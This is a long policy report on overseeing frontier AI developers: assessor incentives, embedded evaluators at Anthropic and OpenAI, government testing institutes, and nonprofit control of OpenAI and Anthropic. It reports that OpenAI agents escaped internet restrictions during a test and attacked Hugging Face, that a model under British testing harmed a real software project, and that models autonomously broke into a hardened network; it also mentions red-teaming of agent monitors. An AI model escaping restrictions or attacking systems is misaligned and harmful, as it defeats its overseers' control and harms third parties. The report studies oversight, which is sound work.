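The plants received random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy bonuses as a package, so the experiment could not fully separate their effects. Copying only the cheapest one would therefore be risky. Random assignment alone, for example, would stop plants from choosing a friendly auditor, but a lazy auditor could still invent readings.

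### One developer, two assessors

The same incentives would apply to an AI developer with a new model to sell. Suppose it can choose between two licensed assessors, each charging $5 million. There is a 30% chance the model has a serious flaw. Fixing it would take a month and cost the developer $300 million in lost sales. The strict assessor finds 90% of such flaws and the lenient one finds 30%.

| | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
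|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a flaw | 30% × 90% = 27% | 30% × 30% = 9% |
| Expected cost of repairs | $81 million | $27 million |
| Chance of releasing a flawed model | 3% | 21% |

Hiring the lenient assessor saves the developer an expected $54 million, more than ten times the fee, and makes the developer seven times as likely to release a flawed model. The lenient assessor will win more customers than its rival without anyone taking a bribe, and it may sincerely believe that its tests are adequate.

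A missed flaw may also cost the developer money later, through lawsuits or lost customers. The strict assessor is cheaper only if that later cost is more than $300 million. If a missed flaw causes $2 billion of damage and the developer expects to pay a tenth of it, or $200 million, the lenient assessor is still cheaper. Ball's protection from lawsuits would reduce the developer's share further, so any scheme that offers it needs especially strong controls on who chooses the assessor.

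Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their assessors, and central payment would remove the lenient assessor's reward for leniency. The government would still need re-checks to identify the lenient assessor, but it would have far fewer assessments to check than in Gujarat's factories. If ten developers each had two assessments a year and five assessors shared the work, each assessor would do only four a year. If the government repeated one assessment in five with a method that caught every flaw, it would have only about a 16% chance each year of finding a flaw that the lenient assessor had missed. Repeating all 20 would raise the chance to about 61%. At $5 million each, the repeats would cost $100 million a year, which companies of this size could easily afford.

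The FRONTIER Act would let the department order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but would not require any. The department could also make the developer obtain the new assessment. Regular re-checks by someone the developer did not choose would be safer.

Better incentives can discourage assessors from lying, but they can't make up for a lack of reliable tests. Gujarat's auditors had instruments that could measure smoke, and many chose to write down false numbers. An AI assessor, even an honest one, may have no reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability. A second check with the same poor test would give the same wrong answer.

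### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The United States has long delegated safety work in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid those who worked for it and appointed them under the agency's supervision.

The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software, known as MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down if just one sensor showed it pointing too high. Bad sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

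In 2013 Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to present it outside the company as an extension of an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

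Outside assessors would face less pressure than Boeing's employees, whose careers depended on the company they were checking. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that assessors be independent of the AI industry is meant to prevent that dependence. But an assessor that earned most of its income from two or three developers would still face some of the same pressure. The Commerce Department could also become as dependent on assessors as the FAA was on Boeing, and would then struggle to notice what the assessors had missed.

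The FAA also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came three months after the analysis, which shows that a public agency can have good information and still act too slowly.

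Congress tightened the rules for delegation in December 2020 but did not end it. The FAA now has to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them. In March 2019, the agency's acting head had told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

### A federal agency instead

Frontier AI has far fewer companies and products than aviation, so a federal agency might be able to do the assessments itself. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. A federal office would not lose customers by being strict, and it could use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. It would also be more directly accountable to voters, because Congress could question the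 people who tested a model instead of the officials who licensed the testing company.

Staffing would be the main practical problem. OpenAI's plan suggests flexible hiring rules and competitive pay, like those Congress allowed for the office that runs the US semiconductor programme. These would help, but the pay probably still wouldn't match the leading developers' salaries. A few hundred people might be enough for ten companies, whereas the FAA would have needed thousands.

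Political interference is harder to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The decision in *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president could press such a centre to approve a friendly company's model or delay a rival's.

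Private assessors would face this danger too, because the government has to license them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who could revoke an assessor's licence. A private assessor might find it easier than a civil servant to complain publicly or go to court. But if most of its business depended on the licence, it would have a strong reason to stay quiet.

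Some people who want stronger public control would still use private auditors. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, called for the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. This division of work is better than leaving both the standards and the testing to the market, because it makes elected officials responsible for how much risk the public has to accept.

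The supervising agency would still need to do some testing itself. A small federal team could repeat private assessors' evaluations, as Medicare's inspectors did in accredited hospitals. This would help keep the assessors honest, and the government would have staff who know how to judge their methods.

### Who should assign the assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Developers could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work, so of the AI proposals, this one is closest to the Gujarat system. The fees would also support new auditing firms. The market will need them, because assignment would do little to keep auditors independent if only two were qualified and a developer soon knew both well.

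But the fees would be voluntary. A developer that expected a poor result could decline to pay, and might hire an auditor of its own choice and advertise the certificate. The scheme would work much better if the law made every large developer take part.

Assigning assessors purely at random would waste time, since an assessor may need months to understand a developer's systems and would have to start again after each rotation. The clearinghouse could keep the same assessor with a developer for two or three years before assigning a new one. It would also have to exclude assessors with conflicts of interest, such as those whose staff had recently worked for the developer or a close rival.

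The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses on what assessors examine. It warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important risks and do more to protect AI companies than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias. The law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The law applied only to tools that strongly influenced a hiring decision, and employers could decide for themselves whether theirs did. Many may have concluded that theirs did not, either correctly or because it suited them.

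Under a narrow law, a frontier developer could avoid a new assessment by arguing that an update was too small to need one. The FRONTIER Act leaves it to the Commerce Department to write criteria for which changes require a new assessment. The department would also need technical staff to check developers' claims about their updates, since a change that looks minor can have large effects.

Assessors also need better tests, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out. Competition might speed up progress, but an assessor that invents a better test has a commercial reason to keep it from its rivals. The government could pay for shared tests and require assessors to report how often their methods miss flaws that testers have planted in models. Planted flaws would also let the government compare strict and lenient assessors without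 waiting for a disaster.

Congress could apply the most important lesson from Gujarat by changing a few lines of the FRONTIER Act. The bill already has the Commerce Department collect registration fees from large developers. The department could also charge those developers for assessments, assign the assessors itself and repeat a fixed share of the assessments.

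## Evaluators inside AI companies and government testing institutes

While Congress considers making outside assessment compulsory, a few developers have already invited assessors into their offices. These assessors, called embedded evaluators, have continuing access similar to an employee's. Britain, the United States and the European Union also have public bodies that examine frontier models, but only the EU's can fine a developer for refusing access.

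### From finished models to internal systems

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release, through an external connection much like a customer's. These tests can show whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that these tests reveal much less about what AI agents do inside an AI company and whether its safeguards would stop them.

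The gap became obvious in mid-2026, when OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluation, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

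METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, has done most of the early work inside companies. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). In March a METR employee also spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

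After the Hugging Face attack, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, which was very little time for an incident of that size. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. According to Charnock and colleagues, there was so much material that the evaluators had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

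In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI, but the two companies have kept their promises to different degrees.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

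METR publishes its own reports, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

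Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute (凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026)). METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It therefore does not depend on fees from the company it evaluates, although it still needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its access.

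Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a commercial consulting firm. Both get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, METR and Transluce, are non-profits. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, and Apollo Research offers a monitoring product alongside its research.

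| Assessor | Agreed work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward; a second study, of monitoring, is likely |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
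| Goodfire | Examines models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. From early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected internal tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. It covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace, but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

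Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because risks from internal use are one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so someone outside management will at least see those results. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

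Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep a true warning out of the reports if only one engineer knew about the problem and OpenAI would not confirm it.

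Goodfire's role is the least like oversight. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but it has a weaker claim to independence than the two non-profits because its client might one day buy it.

Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there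 were no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees that autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak may be biased because OpenAI dismissed him, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

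OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a security hole that hackers could use, but less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, which customers would want to know about immediately. A fixed deadline, such as the 90 days that security researchers often give software companies, would stop a delay from becoming indefinite.

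### A survey with a missing answer

METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material for the review. METR also drew on its earlier review of a different Anthropic report. For that review, it had seen five passages missing from the public version, read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

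In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research.

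METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that anyone had used it to automate a whole field. Anthropic prepared changes to its report, and METR reviewed them in a second document and left its first review online. The case improved the written reasoning, but Anthropic did not have to delay or withdraw a model. Its mistakes could have mattered a great deal if it had used the same argument for a more capable model.

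METR's next big assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

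METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

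In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in the private version of the same report, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

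The public had learned something important that Anthropic played down in its own report, but readers cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to any rival. A second evaluator, or a congressional committee in closed session, could examine the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors.

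### What a bank examiner can demand

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of the largest banks, where regulators keep resident examiners. The examiners' daily work looks similar to that of the evaluators. Bank examiners read internal documents, talk to staff and follow the business for months, so they can notice changes that a short visit would miss.

Examiners of national banks have a very different legal position from AI evaluators. Federal law allows them to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot pick its examiners or dismiss them. If they find dangerous practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. Banks pay for the examinations through compulsory charges that the regulator sets, so a bank cannot cut its examiners' budget after a bad report.

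METR's staff cannot question a reluctant executive under oath or stop a training run. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Two of OpenAI's pilots last six weeks and four months, so OpenAI could simply decline to renew them without having to revoke anything.

Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. A financial auditor with a former partner at the client would normally have to withdraw. But METR's reviews in May and November disagreed with Anthropic on important points, so these ties have not made it a reliable ally of the company, and its lack of legal authority is the more serious weakness.

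METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. Bank regulators keep examination reports and ratings confidential, partly to avoid starting a run on a weak bank. As a result, voters can read more about METR's disagreements with Anthropic than about examiners' findings at their own bank.

Legal powers do not guarantee good oversight either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, though its main regulator had around 65 examiners stationed at the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had found many of its problems, but the Federal Reserve had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

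Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to strengthen the current arrangements without waiting for a law. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A named executive would have to respond to their recommendations, and serious disputes would go to the board. If the company still did nothing, evaluators could take the worst cases to the government. This last step matters most, but it requires a public body with the power to act on those cases.

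### Public testers in London, Washington and Brussels

The British government created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, within its science and technology department. The team that became the institute started with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, which makes it unusually strong for a government body. But it has no legal power to demand access to models, so it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily.

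The American testing institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026. CAISI can publish guidance and test models that companies offer it, but it cannot block a release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

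CAISI is also exposed to political pressure. In April 2026 it was reportedly about to get a new director (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*), and by November a White House office had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Voters can hold a president responsible for what the centre does, which they cannot do with METR's board. But they would struggle to tell whether an unfavourable test result had been softened before publication.

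The EU AI Office is much more powerful. It is part of the European Commission and had about 125 staff in 2025, though only some of them worked on the most capable models. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

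A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the office. The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, they can send the office a formal alert. The alert may lead to an evaluation of the model that officials might have preferred to avoid, but the Commission decides how to respond.

The EU also involves private evaluators. Its code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models in certain circumstances. This resembles the American proposals for licensed assessors, except that a regulator with its own powers already backs the evaluators. The office's main weakness is likely to be staffing, because developers pay much better, and legal access to a model is of little use without staff who can analyse what the office receives.

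### Government by export control

In mid-2026 the White House issued an executive order on the government's access to models before release. Such an order can direct federal agencies, but a president generally needs a law from Congress to make companies hand over their models. Pre-release testing in the United States therefore still depends largely on the companies' consent.

After the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, developers were less free to refuse federal requests for early access, since they could hardly assume that refusing was safe.

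The episode showed that the government can act quickly. But Congress wrote the export laws to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and those laws set no test that a model must pass before Americans can use it. If a testing body had applied a clear legal standard and published its reasons, Anthropic would have known what it had to meet, and the public could have judged whether officials had treated the company fairly.

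### Breaking into a company for $168

The British institute's recent work on hacking shows how useful public testing can be. It builds simulated company networks and tests whether an AI model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network in every completed attempt.

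That network was well protected, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. Both models did original security research to break in. A typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to the institute's report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, never succeeded.

Skilled human attackers are expensive and scarce, and a successful attack on a hardened network for $168 suggests that cost will no longer limit how many companies criminals can target. The results also show the danger growing so quickly that a law based on what models could do in April would have been badly out of date by December.

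The institute also listed conditions that made the attacks easier. It had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results do not prove that an ordinary customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a bank. A legislature would need to ask how easily users can get around the safeguards and how often a real security team would spot the attack in time.

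OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for hacking on its own scale, and the institute said its results supported that rating. The public test is still valuable because it lets legislators compare models from different companies on the same network, without relying on each company's choice of tests. But the institute published about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, and it would have had no power to stop the release.

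### When the tester causes the accident

Testing dangerous models carries its own risks. In July 2026, a model that the British institute was testing took harmful actions against a real software project outside the test. The institute had left the model connected to the internet with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The institute said nobody came to harm, and it published its investigation in October. Anthropic, which made the model, published a separate assessment.

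Both organisations deserve credit for publishing. But neither was a neutral investigator, because the institute had reason to blame the model and Anthropic had reason to blame the test conditions. An aviation accident would go to an investigator with no stake in the airline or the manufacturer. AI testing has no equivalent, although other evaluators could do the job if the institute and the developer both gave them full access.

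The institute answers to elected politicians. A minister is responsible for its department, a parliamentary committee can question its leaders, and the National Audit Office can examine how it spends public money. None of them is likely to know whether a test needed internet access, so they would need their own technical advisers to judge the institute's explanation. Parliament could also require the institute to report any accident outside a test within a few days, as many of the proposed laws would require AI companies to do.

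Private evaluators have fewer people watching them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and had later probed its computer systems. METR said it believes they saw nothing sensitive. It did not have to tell the public about either incident, even though an evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would be a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. METR would also be an awkward choice to investigate the British institute, because the institute helps fund METR.

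## Non-profit control of AI developers

An embedded evaluator can publish a warning, but the developer decides what to do about it. An overseer within the developer's legal structure could also replace the people who ignored the warning. A non-profit controls OpenAI, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, and most of the members who did so lost their seats within a week.

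### OpenAI from charity to capped profits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return for investors. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations, and training larger models cost far more.

In 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, set up a company that could take investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company and had a legal duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".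 Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six board members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They needed nobody's permission, and they gave the staff and investors almost no explanation. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

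An independent review attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, according to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). The common account of a safety board losing to commercial interests is therefore only partly right. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that board members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the board had full formal control of the company but lacked reliable information about what the company was doing.

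Sam Altman's removal and return as OpenAI's chief executive is evidence that legal control has limits. The non-profit had the legal right to choose OpenAI's leaders, but the staff could leave together and take their knowledge with them, and Microsoft was ready to employ them. The board might have kept more support if it had published its evidence, although employees with shares to sell would still have had a strong reason to want Altman back.

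### How two attorneys general kept the non-profit in charge

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its non-profit would no longer oversee. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. State charity law complicated the plan. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the beneficiaries of non-profits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, opened a review in October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also involved because he supervises charitable assets in his state.

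In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". But before it sent that reply in May, OpenAI had dropped the most contested part of its plan and announced that the non-profit would keep control. Jennings attributes the change to pressure from her and Bonta.

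OpenAI also asked a commission to advise on the non-profit's future. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, convened it, and its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. After consulting more than 500 people from non-profits and community groups, the commission urged OpenAI in July 2025 to fund the non-profit generously and involve the public in its work. OpenAI responded with a $50 million fund for community organisations. However, the commission advised on philanthropy and had no say over who would control the company.

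The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, as planned, but stayed under the non-profit's control. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a special class of stock that controls the board. In return for not objecting, the two attorneys general obtained a list of commitments. The main ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are:

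- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, at least one more person had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
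- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The Foundation must tell Bonta's office 21 days before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a loss of its own right to appoint directors.

According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the directors' duty on safety and the committee's power to stop a release. He was right to single these out, because an ordinary board that delayed a profitable model would have to justify the delay to shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors would break the company's charter by putting profits first.

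These controls have gaps. The Foundation's board may give up its special stock, and with it control of the company, at any time. Bonta would get notice but no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop it. The Foundation has the "sole" right to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so shareholders could also hold that power. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the initial everyday decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to change them.

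### The safety committee's first year

When the attorneys general approved the deal, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence emerged the following May, at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, had sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said that nobody at the company had resisted.

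This is the clearest known case of a non-profit slowing a frontier developer, and it became public only because Kolter was under oath. He did not give enough detail to show whether the delays lasted days or months, or what worried the committee.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of their evaluations, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking tests three days later, and about 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. These details come from a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. The campaigners could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the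 earlier warnings.

The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened. But its members are part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired staff to make grants. It can overrule the company on safety, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

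In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He is a leading AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at the US government's testing centre. He observes the company's board without a vote (OpenAI Foundation), so he seems to meet the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation, about seven weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify. His appointment gives the committee much more expertise, but he and Kolter still need staff who can examine internal records before an accident.

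### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but no charity owns it. Its founders, who had left OpenAI, set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep investors from gaining full control of the board. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors, a number set to rise in stages to three. The trust now elects four directors on a seven-seat board.

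The trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits, so the trustees do not gain when Anthropic's share price rises. The company describes them as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). In October 2026 there were four, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

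- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

The fifth place had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests he had favoured the company as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to be independent of management, and the next one may wonder whether a well-paid job will follow. A cooling-off period of a few years, like the one Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors, would remove the temptation to favour the company.

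Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, who serve one-year terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public. It also shows that a single vacancy can end the trust's board majority. In early October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote in a tie.

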